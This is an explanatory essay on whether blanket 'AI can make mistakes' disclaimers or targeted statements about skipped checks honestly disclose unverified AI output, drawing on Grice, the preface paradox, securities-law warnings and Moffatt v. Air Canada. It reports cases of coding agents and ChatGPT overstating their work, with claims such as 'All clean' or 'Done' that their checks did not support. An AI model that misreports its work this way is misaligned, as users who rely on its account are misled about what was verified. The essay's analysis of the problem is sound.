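# Blanket disclaimers versus targeted statements that an AI output was not verified

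## What an unverified output is, and two ways of disclosing it

AI assistants give users code, answers, summaries and finished tasks, often before anybody has checked them. An assistant, or the company behind it, can disclose this in two ways. A *blanket disclaimer*, such as "AI can make mistakes," is the same caveat on every output, or on every output of a kind, regardless of what anybody checked. A *targeted statement*, such as "I did not run this on your data," appears only when it applies, and it specifies which check was not made and on which part of the work. Besides precision, the two differ in ways that affect whether the disclosure is honest, what a user can learn from it, and whether people heed it.

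### A migration script

A company stores each customer's address as a single line of text and wants separate fields for street, city and postcode. A developer asks a coding assistant for a migration script, a program that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing records into the new structure. The assistant writes the script and runs the project's unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual functions on made-up inputs. They pass. The assistant never runs the script on a copy of the real data, where some addresses have no postcode and a few have two. It could close in any of three ways:

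- "The migration script is finished and all unit tests pass."
- "The migration script is finished and all unit tests pass. AI can make mistakes, please check."
- "The migration script is finished and all unit tests pass. I have not run it on a copy of the real data."

Nothing in any of the three is false. The script is the same in each case, with the same chance of wrecking the address table. But only the message that mentions the real data lets the developer see that one particular run is still outstanding. (Whether the other two mislead depends on implicature, that is, on what a reader is entitled to infer from an utterance beyond its literal content.)

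### What counts as verification

Verifying an output means checking it against something other than itself. An assistant that only rereads its answer has not verified it, even if it finds no errors. An assistant's claim to have checked an answer is not verification either, because the claim can be false. *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023), written after a lawyer submitted invented cases to a court, describes how ChatGPT falsely claimed to have double-checked a case citation.

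How an output is verified depends on the kind of work. To verify code, someone usually runs it on some input, in some environment, and compares what happens with what should happen. To verify a citation, someone has to open the source and read it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* advises readers to make sure that linked sources really support the answer, which takes more than checking that the links work. To verify a calculation, someone has to redo it, by hand or by program, though this won't reveal that a figure was copied wrongly in the first place. A factual claim has to be compared with evidence from outside the model. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises checking important information in more than one place, but two web pages that copied the same press release provide little independent confirmation.

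Anthropic argues in its teaching material for users that work with no obvious test can still be checked. For example, a content writer can draw up a rubric for voice, tone and format, and a lawyer can define rules for checking generated contract language. These checks are less exact than running a program, but they still compare the output with a standard set beforehand.

Every check tests a particular thing under particular conditions, and it is easy to lose sight of both. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks over many steps. In two of its cases, an agent relied on a check that had not tested what the agent went on to claim. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the output line saying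 that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the tool had run, not that it had found no errors, and later validation turned up a formatting error. Another agent reported a repair as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to the previous version of the software.

So "unverified" is an incomplete description unless it names a check. An output is unverified *with respect to* a given check if nobody has run that check on it. The migration script's functions passed a test with made-up addresses, but nobody has tested the script on the records it will have to move. Very little of what an assistant produces has passed every relevant check, though less of it now goes completely unchecked because more assistants run their own tests.

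### Verification status and confidence

An output's *verification status* is what was and was not checked. *Confidence* is how likely the output is to be right. People often confuse the two because checking usually raises confidence, but an output can be likely to be right without having been checked, or doubtful even after checking.

Suppose the developer notices a spelling mistake in a comment at the top of the script, which the computer ignores. The assistant corrects it and runs nothing afterwards. The edit is untested but almost certainly right, so it would be silly to call it "uncertain", though "not rerun since the last edit" would be accurate.

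The script as a whole has passed its tests, but there is still good reason to doubt it, because the test addresses were tidy and the real ones are not. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a real database migration. The task required the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But when a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before the step that made sure the indexes existed. The passing tests did not establish anything about such a table when its indexes were missing.

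A little arithmetic shows how a tested output can stay doubtful. Say the migration script has a 70% chance of being right before any test. A correct script always passes the unit tests, but so do 90% of faulty ones, since the made-up addresses seldom trigger the faults. After a pass, the probability that the script is right is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.72.

The tests have barely moved it. Suppose instead that the assistant rehearses the migration on a copy of the real data, and that only 10% of faulty scripts would get through. A pass then gives

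0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96.

The figures are invented, but with any figures, how much a pass counts for depends on how likely the check was to fail a bad script. "I tested it" is true after either test, so a reader has to know which one it was to begin to tell 72% from 96%.

Verification status and confidence also require different kinds of knowledge from the assistant. Verification status is a matter of record, since the log of commands shows whether there was a run on the copied data. Confidence is an estimate, and OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that "Confidence isn't reliability", since the model may express high confidence in wrong answers. An assistant that judges its own accuracy poorly could therefore still report correctly what it ran, provided that its report follows the log. Often it does not. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim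 in more than a third of the work reports they sampled.

### Four features of a notice

The two practices differ in whether the notice varies with the case, what it covers, who writes it, and whether it concerns the system's general fallibility or a particular check that was not done.

The footers of the large assistants are the plainest blanket disclaimers. Microsoft told administrators of its workplace assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, that it was adding a line to the bottom of each chat: "AI-generated content may be incorrect." Microsoft (2025) later announced a control that lets organisations customise the disclaimer's appearance in Copilot Chat, and said the disclaimer will always be visible. For the individual version, Microsoft (2026) describes reminders in the interface that Copilot can make mistakes. Google's wording for AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results,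 is "AI responses may include mistakes." Further down, the company's help page has a blunter statement, "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes." For Gemini, Google's chat assistant, BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes a persistent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." OpenAI's help text includes "Please check important information."

None of these disclaimers depends on the answer above it. The company writes each one to cover everything the assistant produces, and each is about the system. Microsoft's design guidance *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* uses Gemini's disclaimer as its example of the principle in its title. The title describes such notices fairly, since they concern how good the tool is and don't cover what it did for a particular answer. An organisation that customises the Copilot disclaimer changes how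 it looks to staff, but this doesn't connect the disclaimer to what Copilot checked.

Yang and colleagues provide a model for a targeted statement. An agent had rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested its start-up in isolation, using a mock client in place of the real service. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the 19-millisecond result, stating that it was obtained with a mock client, and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." They propose that a claim of success include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and whatever remains unverified. They call this a design proposal and note that its effect on readers' decisions is still untested.

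Authorship matters least of the four features to the definitions. Most blanket disclaimers come from the interface and most targeted statements from the model, but either source can produce either kind. A model that ends every reply with "I may be wrong, so please verify this" is giving a blanket disclaimer. An interface can produce a targeted statement without the model by checking the command log and displaying "not run on real data" beside the migration script.

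A better test is whether the notice would still be there if the assistant had made the check. Copilot's line would still be there, but the sentence about the copy of the real data would not.

### Mixed forms

Many notices fall between the two, and the most instructive is a note attached to all code and nothing else. GitHub gives the advice behind such a note when it tells Copilot users to always validate the code the tool suggests. A note reading "this code is untested" under every script is a blanket disclaimer, though it sounds targeted because it names a check. It would appear even under code the assistant had just run, where it would be false. If the assistant couldn't run code, the note would be true each time, but it would still be fixed text and would stay in place if the assistant later gained that ability.

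Other notices vary with the topic. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Google adds a recommendation to consult a professional to its general line about mistakes when the answer is medical. Users see this notice only after they click "Show more", below the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. Willison's proposal goes further. The interface would recognise the kind of request and show a suitable tip, such as a warning about legal cases when somebody asks for them. He thought ChatGPT's footer at the time, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", was clearly inadequate. His tips would be more specific than a footer, but a request for case law would trigger one whether or not anybody had looked the cases up.

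Guidewire's *Disclaimer*, a page of guidance for interface designers, combines general wording with targeted placement. Its default notice reads, "AI can make mistakes. Verify important information and double check responses." It tells designers to place the notice next to the content it describes rather than in a global footer, and to omit it where there is no genuine limitation to communicate. If a designer followed that last rule strictly, the notice would appear only where there was a limitation, but its wording would be the same each time.

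Google has also offered something close to the reverse of a disclaimer. In 2024, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a feature that let users request a check of Gemini's statements against Google Search, though it skipped some content, such as code and tables.

| Notice | Varies with | Covers | Written by | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's footer | Nothing | Every response | The company | General fallibility |
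| "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" | Whether the run took place | The script on existing records | The model | A missing check |
| "This code is untested", on all code | Type of output | All code, including code that ran | Either | A check, missing or not |
| Google's medical notice | Topic | Medical answers | The company | Fallibility, and the need for a professional |
| Willison's tips | Type of request | Answers to such requests | The company | A known weakness |
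| Gemini's double-check | The statement | Statements, but not code or tables | The interface | Checks made |

### Why a reader may assume that somebody checked

Disclosure would matter less if users took every output for a rough draft. There are at least three reasons why they may not.

A polished document suggests that somebody has gone over it, because in human work polish tends to come late, after the author has reviewed the content. A language model produces polished text at once. OpenAI's guide for families describes responses that seem confident and fluent but have no grounding in verified information, and Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that its assistant, Claude, can display quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

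Visible tool use also gives the impression that an output was checked, and here the impression is partly correct. The developer with the migration script can see that the assistant ran tests, and a user of a search-enabled assistant sees links under the answer. Neither shows that everything that needed checking was checked, though it is natural to suppose so. Microsoft cautions that Copilot may misrepresent even the high-authority web pages it draws on, so the links show where the material came from but not that anybody compared the answer with it. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done," but it had sent them to the wrong place, and the request the user cared about had not received them.

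A human engineer who hands a colleague a migration script and says "finished" has normally tested it on a copy of the database, or says that she hasn't. Her colleague relies on this without thinking about it. How far people expect the same of an AI assistant is an empirical question, but the assistant's message has the same form and arrives at the same point in the work. The developer may also have little else to rely on. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, and that the agent's own report often becomes the main account of what it changed and established.

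## Whether a general disclaimer makes unchecked work honest

The three messages that could accompany the migration script are all true, so if one of them is dishonest, it must be because of what it leads the developer to believe. Philosophers usually draw on Paul Grice's work to explain how a true statement can mislead. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he distinguished what a speaker *says*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates* by saying it.

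In one of Paul Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver may conclude that the passer-by thinks the garage is open, or might be, and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be no help. He may conclude this even though the sentence itself doesn't mean that the garage is open. If the passer-by knew that it was shut, the remark would be true but misleading.

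Grice traced such inferences to a *Cooperative Principle*, which is that people normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He grouped its maxims under four headings. A speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), should not say what she believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for (Quality), should be relevant (Relation), and should be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). The hearer assumes that she is following these maxims. Roughly, she implicates *q* by saying *p* if she would have to believe *q* for saying *p* to be cooperative, and if she expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

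People have similar expectations of practical help. Grice wrote that someone mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, and that a cook who needs sugar doesn't expect to be handed salt. A coding assistant both talks and does work, so a developer may have such expectations of both what it says and what it does.

In Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature, the hearer observes that the speaker "has done nothing to stop me thinking that q" and concludes that the speaker intends them to think q, or is at least willing to allow it. So a speaker can implicate something false without setting out to deceive anyone, by letting the hearer go on believing it.

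### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on a blanket disclaimer runs as follows:

1. Handing over work as finished implies that somebody has made the ordinary checks for work of that kind.
2. A speaker who foresees that a hearer will draw a false conclusion, and who can cheaply prevent it, should do so.
3. A general disclaimer does not prevent it, because the disclaimer is equally compatible with somebody having made the checks.

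If all three premises hold, an assistant that skipped the run on the copied data misleads the developer by ending its message with "AI can make mistakes, please check", even though every word of the message is true. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

### Whether "finished" implies "checked"

Grice's maxims give reasons both for and against the first premise. Under the maxim of Quality, an assistant that calls a script finished should have adequate evidence that it is. What counts as adequate depends on the use, and most engineers would want a rehearsal before a script rewrites every customer's address. Under the maxim of Quantity, though, the developer could infer that there was no rehearsal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which implicates that not all of them do, since a speaker who knew that all did would be expected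 to say so. Similarly, "all unit tests pass" may suggest that the assistant ran only unit tests, because it would be expected to mention a rehearsal of the migration.

An experienced database engineer might well read the message this way. A developer who doesn't know that a rehearsal is the usual next step can't, because she doesn't know what stronger statement the assistant could have made. So the first premise is more plausible when an assistant lists none of its checks than when it lists some. If a legal memo cites eight cases and doesn't mention checking, the reader has no list in which to find a gap. A lawyer who gets such a memo from a junior colleague assumes that the junior has opened the cases.

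Users can know that AI assistants make mistakes and still assume that a particular piece of work was checked. A developer knows that her human colleagues make mistakes too, yet she takes "finished" as a sign that they tested the work. She would draw the same conclusion about an assistant unless she believed that assistants don't run tests. That belief was reasonable when chatbots couldn't run code, but it isn't for a coding agent that runs tests on some tasks and skips them on others. The objection that users know what they are dealing with has therefore lost force as the tools have improved.

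There is little direct evidence of what users assume. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, and they call it an open question how readily consumers accept unverified answers from such systems. For now, the first premise rests on the norms for each kind of work, which are clear in law and software engineering but much vaguer for, say, a holiday itinerary.

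A philosopher could also object that Grice's definition concerns what a speaker thinks, and a language model has no beliefs. This may be right about Grice, but it is a weak defense for the company. The company built a product that reports on its own work in the first person, and it can foresee what people who have to act on those reports will conclude.

### What a speaker owes to a hearer who may misunderstand

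The second premise seems at first to ask too much. The assistant didn't try the script on a different version of the database software, or during a power cut, and it couldn't list every check it didn't make. A speaker also isn't to blame for every careless inference a hearer draws.

The words "foresees" and "cheaply" are meant to address this. Few developers would assume that the assistant had simulated a power cut, so leaving it out creates no false belief. But a developer might assume that the assistant had done a rehearsal on the copied data, and saying that it hadn't takes twelve words. She could ask, "Did you try it on the real data?", which is even shorter, but she has no reason to ask if she already believes that it did.

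A harder difficulty is that the premise applies only to a speaker who knows that the check is missing. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often claim more than their records support, and some of these agents may in effect have lost track of what they did. In that case the fault shifts to whoever built a system that reports on its work without consulting its log, since the builder can foresee the false belief and the log is available.

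### Whether the disclaimer cancels the inference

The best objection to the third premise comes from Grice's own theory. A speaker can *cancel* an implicature by adding a clause that states or implies that she is opting out of the usual expectations, or by speaking in a context that makes this clear. If she says "Some athletes smoke" and then adds "Indeed, all do," she no longer implies that some don't. Perhaps "AI can make mistakes" likewise cancels the suggestion that somebody has checked the output.

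To cancel the suggestion that the work was checked, however, a disclaimer would have to address that suggestion, as the cancelling clauses in the literature do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* discusses a speaker who says that something looks red to him, then adds that he doesn't mean to imply any reason to doubt that it is red. He names the inference and withdraws it. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't withdraw the inference, because it is compatible with the inferred claim even when that claim is stated openly. "I ran the script on a copy of the real data. AI can make mistakes, please check" is an ordinary message. But "I ran the script on a copy of the real data. I have not run it on a copy of the real data" is a contradiction, so a reader who accepts the targeted statement has to give up the false belief.

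Asking readers to check the output does little to disclose that it hasn't been checked. People often ask a colleague to look over work they have already checked themselves, and the "double-check" in Gemini's footer, taken literally, even suggests a first check.

The third premise holds for the footers in use because they are about mistakes, but it would fail for a footer about checks. For example, a company could put "Do not assume that this assistant has tested anything unless it says so" under every output. This would cancel the inference without contradicting it.

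A reader who takes the footer "AI can make mistakes" to mean "nobody has checked this" will often be wrong, because the same footer appears under answers that the assistant has checked and answers that it has not. A defender of the footer may reply that everybody now understands it this way, much as "draft" stamped on a page means more than the word itself. Grice's contextual cancellation leaves room for such a convention, but conventions of this kind depend on consistent use. If readers differ about what the footer means, the company can't rely on the most cautious reading, because the people most at risk don't share it.

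A vague caveat can itself create a false impression when the model writes it. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than the first person needs, so they would naturally infer that the second doesn't know the town. Similarly, a model that ends its message with "there may be errors, so please verify" suggests that it can't be more specific, which is false if its log shows exactly which run is missing.

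### The dilemma of constant wording

Part of the problem with disclaimer footers is logical and doesn't depend on how readers behave. Suppose a company wants to put the same sentence under every piece of code, but its assistant has tested only some of the code. "This code is untested" would be false wherever the tests ran. "This code may contain errors" would always be true, so it couldn't show which code was tested. No rewording can avoid both problems while some code is tested and some isn't, because any fixed sentence either implies that the code is untested or doesn't.

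Even if a company accepts an occasional false notice because it errs on the side of caution, a developer who believes the notice will repeat work the assistant has already done, and one who catches the error has a reason to disbelieve the next one.

The conditional footer, "Do not assume that this assistant has tested anything unless it says so", can appear unchanged under every message without becoming false. But it informs a developer about a particular script only when read with the message above it, so its usefulness depends on accurate, targeted statements there about what the assistant checked.

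### The preface paradox

General caveats can still be sincere and meaningful, as a puzzle in epistemology shows. *The Paradox of the Preface* (David Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his long book but apologises in the preface for the errors that remain, because readers have always found some in his earlier books. He believes each statement, and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true, but each seems reasonable, and an author who refused to admit to any errors would seem less rational.

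Probability takes away much of the mystery. Say that the book contains 300 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 300 are true is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The author can be very sure of every statement and about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. (Whether a person should fully *believe* something that is merely 99% likely is the part that philosophers still argue about.)

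An AI company is in much the same position with all the answers its assistant will give this year. It can be certain that some will be wrong without being able to tell which, and a footer that admits this is sincere and true. The footer also informs anyone who thought the system was infallible. To that extent, the paradox shows that the general disclaimer is justified.

But the apology in the preface barely changes how likely any particular statement is to be false. In the example, each statement has a 1% chance of being false, and learning that the book contains at least one error raises that chance to 0.01 / 0.951, or about 1.05%. The author can go on asserting the statement because his grounds for it are as good as before.

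Makinson's author is reasonable because he has grounds for each thing he asserts and doesn't know where the errors are. This defence no longer applies if he knows he never compared the quotation on page 112 with its source. Readers can't learn this from his general apology, which would read the same if he had checked the quotation. An assistant that knows which run it skipped is in the same position.

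### What American courts have asked of a warning

US securities law has long been a rough test of the same argument. Companies that sell shares or bonds make optimistic statements about the future and add warnings to them. When the predictions fail and investors sue, courts have to decide whether the warnings kept the statements from being misleading.

*In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), a federal appeals court decision written by Judge Becker, concerned $675 million of bonds that Donald Trump's companies had sold in 1988 to buy, complete and open the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The bonds paid 14%, when good corporate bonds paid 9%. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover all its debt payments. After learning that the companies planned to file for bankruptcy, bondholders sued, arguing that nobody had honestly or reasonably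 held that belief.

The investors lost because the warnings were so specific. The prospectus said that the casino had no operating history, that nobody had run one of that size in Atlantic City, and that the third interest payment would fall due before the summer season, when casinos there earn the most. It also warned that if the partnership defaulted before the building was complete, a foreclosure sale would not raise enough to repay the bonds. Becker held that no reasonable investor could have read all this and still thought the bonds safe.

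Becker wrote that a "vague or blanket (boilerplate) disclaimer" that merely mentions risk will ordinarily be inadequate. The warnings have to be "substantive and tailored" to the statement that the investors challenge. The Taj Mahal warnings passed this test, so he did not have to decide a case about boilerplate, and "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. But his reason, that a bare mention of risk doesn't correct the particular false belief, is close to the third premise.

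Becker also quoted the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* on true statements that accompany a misleading one. The Court had written that "not every mixture with the true will neutralize the deceptive," and that the deception remains if only a financial analyst could spot the tension between the two. Similarly, an expert could work out from "all unit tests pass" that the migration script has not been tried on the real addresses, but the developer may be using an assistant because she is not an expert.

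The opinion also supports a limit on the second premise. The bondholders complained that the prospectus omitted the amount the casino would need to win to pay its debts, about $1.3 million a day. Becker thought a reader who already knew the casino's size and the risks didn't need this figure. He also refused to require companies to compare themselves with their competitors in every respect, partly because investors would then face what the Supreme Court had called "an avalanche of trivial information". By analogy, an assistant that has disclosed that there was no rehearsal doesn't also have to list each unusual address format that a rehearsal might have caught.

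In 1995 Congress put a version of the rule into statute. The statute, reproduced in Harman International Industries' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make things turn out differently. Lawyers call this protection a *safe harbour*. It also applies when the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

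Warnings from Harman, a maker of audio and navigation equipment for cars, tested what counts as "meaningful". In April 2007 Sidney Harman told listeners on an earnings call that the company's plan to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices that year was proceeding. He expected the stock of unsold devices in Europe to fall from $75 million to about $15 million by the end of June. The moderator had opened the call by warning that such statements were subject to risks and uncertainties, and had referred listeners to the company's filings. That August the annual report cautioned that Harman's products "may not satisfy shifting consumer demand". But according to the investors, a design change had already made all the older devices in the warehouse obsolete by the time of the April call. When the company cut its forecast in January 2008, its shares fell in one day from $68.97 to $43.00.

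A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Harman's investors in June 2015. According to Simpson Thacher's *Circuit Court Decisions Addressing the PSLRA's Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (2015), the judges found that the warnings were not specific to the company, tailored to the statements or consistent with the historical facts. Justia's *In Re: Harman Int'l Indus.* (2015) summarises the court as finding that the warnings were themselves misleading because they ignored facts about the devices that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know. Cohen Milstein, which represented the investors, takes the ruling to mean that a warning is not meaningful if the risk has already come about. The court also refused to treat the annual report's description of device sales as "very strong" as mere "puffery", or vague boasting, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Revives Harman Investors'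 Securities Action* (2015).

The judges assumed the investors' allegations were true and decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead. Harman International Industries argued that the statute makes a company's knowledge irrelevant once it has given meaningful warnings, and that most appeals courts had read it this way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016. According to Orrick, another law firm, this left the lower courts divided over whether a company's state of mind affects the value of its warnings.

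The parallel with AI is closest when an assistant knows of a failure. If it ran the migration on the copied data, saw the script break on addresses with two postcodes and then wrote "errors are possible", it would be presenting a known fact as a risk, as Harman allegedly did. The case is milder if the assistant never ran the migration, since nothing has yet gone wrong. But the assistant has already skipped a check, and "please check, there may be errors" still presents that as an open possibility.

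The comparison has limits. The safe harbour covers only forecasts, such as the agent's assurance in Yang and colleagues' case that a plugin "should start normally". "Finished" and "tested" are claims about the present and the past, so it wouldn't cover them. Courts also decide liability, which a dishonest company can escape if its opponents can't prove what it knew. And while an investor may read one prospectus before a large purchase, a developer may receive dozens of messages in a day, and a section of risk factors under each would be no use to her.

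### Responsibility for a chatbot's answer

The best-known ruling about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claim decided by a tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about $1,630 and applied in time, but the airline refused.

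Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also pointed out that the correct information was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

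The case bears on the objection that users ought to know better, because the adjudicator, Rivers, thought it reasonable for Moffatt not to double-check the chatbot, even though Moffatt had the means to do so in front of him. Blanchard and colleagues go further and take the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection from liability. The decision weakly supports that conclusion, because Rivers discussed no disclaimer on the chatbot and so never had to decide whether one would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list written within days of the ruling, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

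The case establishes, at least for one tribunal, that a company can't treat its chatbot as separate from itself, so the company is responsible if the chatbot's answer misleads a customer. The company must take reasonable care to keep such answers accurate, though a customer who brings a claim has to prove that it failed to take that care.

### What disclosure can do to the person who discloses

A disclaimer may affect the conduct of whoever gives it, as well as the reader's beliefs. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, had a better look and suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate.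 The rest earned more if it was high, and some of the students they advised were told how their adviser was paid.

Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden interest in high estimates suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew of the conflict, by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. Cain and colleagues concluded that disclosure had helped the advisers but not the people they advised.

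They offered two explanations. One is *moral licensing*, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels freer to act on the conflict. The other is strategic, since an adviser who expects clients to discount the advice inflates the figure to offset it. The same three researchers reported further evidence of the effect in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but it does not always appear. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a different game between advisers and clients and reported the result in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, the prospect of disclosing it led many to avoid it.

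The people who build and sell an assistant could plausibly behave like Cain's advisers. Testing takes time and money, and a product team that has put "AI can make mistakes" under every answer may feel that it has done its duty to the user, and so spend less on making the assistant check its work. This is conjecture, because the advisers disclosed a payment that gave them a reason to mislead, not the fallibility of a product, and nobody in those experiments was deciding how much to test. Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that a targeted statement might have the opposite effect. If the assistant must either run the script on the copied data or admit that it didn't, its makers have a reason to make it run the script.

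Moral licensing is a doubtful explanation for the model's own behaviour, because it depends on feelings of obligation and release that nobody has shown a language model to have. Training could still produce similar behaviour if the people or programs that score answers penalise unchecked work less when it ends with a caveat. A researcher could look for this behaviour without knowing whether the model has such feelings. She would give the model the same programming tasks twice, tell it in half of the runs that a disclaimer will appear under its answer, and use the command logs to compare how often it runs the tests.

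## What a reader learns from a notice and from its absence

Suppose the developer with the migration script gets 100 scripts from the same assistant over a month. The assistant has run 70 of them on realistic data and has not run the other 30. She can't tell which are which by looking at them, and she would rather not check all 100 herself. Even an honest notice is useful to her only if it helps her decide which scripts to check.

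### How many bits a notice carries

In information theory, *mutual information* measures how much learning one thing reduces a person's uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Before the developer sees any notice, each script has a 30% chance of being untested. Her uncertainty about whether the assistant tested it is

−0.3 × log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits.

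If the assistant attaches a targeted statement to all 30 untested scripts and to none of the 70 tested ones, the reader can tell whether any given script was tested. The practice therefore gives her 0.88 bits of information per script on average, a little less than a coin toss would, because the two possibilities aren't equally likely. Most scripts have no statement, and she learns from its absence that they were tested.

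If the same disclaimer appears under all 100 scripts, the chance that a given script is untested is 30% both before and after a reader sees the disclaimer. The mutual information between the disclaimer and whether a script was tested is zero, and stronger wording can't raise it. A reader who saw "This script is probably broken" under every script would learn no more about which ones the assistant had tested than if she saw "AI can make mistakes" under every script.

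People's responses to labels on text hint at this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them either to a person or to an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

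### What the information is worth in minutes

Bits measure how much the developer learns, but she also needs to know whether the information is useful. Suppose 2% of the tested scripts and 20% of the untested ones are faulty. That gives an average of 1.4 faults among the 70 tested scripts and 6 among the 30 untested ones, or 7.4 in all. Checking a script takes her 10 minutes and, for simplicity, always finds any fault. A fault she misses takes 100 minutes to repair later.

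A check takes her 10 minutes and a fault loses her 100 minutes, so she should check a script when the chance of a fault is more than 10/100, or 10%.

Under a blanket disclaimer, she can't tell the scripts apart, and each has a 7.4% chance of a fault. This is below the 10% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so she checks nothing and loses 7.4 × 100 = 740 minutes. If the footer said "please check" and she did so every time, she would spend 1,000 minutes to avoid losing 740. A user who ignores such a footer may have worked out that checking everything takes more time than it saves.

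With accurate targeted statements, she checks only the 30 untested scripts, which takes 300 minutes. The 1.4 faults among the tested scripts add another 140, for a total of 440. The real saving could be larger, because she also learns what to do from a statement that names the missing run. If that cut each check from 10 minutes to 5, her total would be 290.

The same 0.88 bits can also be useless. Suppose that 7% of tested scripts and 8% of untested ones were faulty, because the assistant's tests seldom caught anything. Both figures are below 10%, so she wouldn't check either kind of script. A targeted statement about a weak test is accurate and informative in the technical sense, but it doesn't help her decide what to check.

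### When the assistant flags only some of its untested work

So far the assistant has attached a statement to every untested script. Suppose it flags only 15 of the 30, and a fault wastes 200 minutes, so that a check is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5%.

A developer who takes silence to mean "tested" will spend 150 minutes checking the 15 flagged scripts and leave the other 85 unchecked. Those 85 include 15 untested scripts, whose 3 faults lose her 600 minutes, and 70 tested ones, whose 1.4 faults lose her another 280. She loses 1,030 minutes in total.

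Under a blanket disclaimer she would have done slightly better. Every script would have had a 7.4% chance of a fault, which is now above her threshold, so she would have checked all 100 and lost 1,000 minutes. With full flagging she would have lost only 580 minutes.

Flagging only some untested scripts can therefore be worse than flagging none, because the developer may skip checks she would otherwise have made. It does no harm where she wouldn't have made those checks. When a fault loses her only 100 minutes, for example, she checks nothing under a blanket footer, and flagging half the untested scripts reduces her loss from 740 minutes to 590.

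A warier developer, who knows that the assistant flags only half of its untested work, would calculate that the 85 silent scripts contain 4.4 faults, a rate of 5.2%. This is just over her 5% threshold, so she checks them all and loses 1,000 minutes, the same as with a footer. Flagging half of the untested scripts gives her about 0.31 bits of information per script, little more than a third of what full flagging gives, because most of her uncertainty is about the silent scripts.

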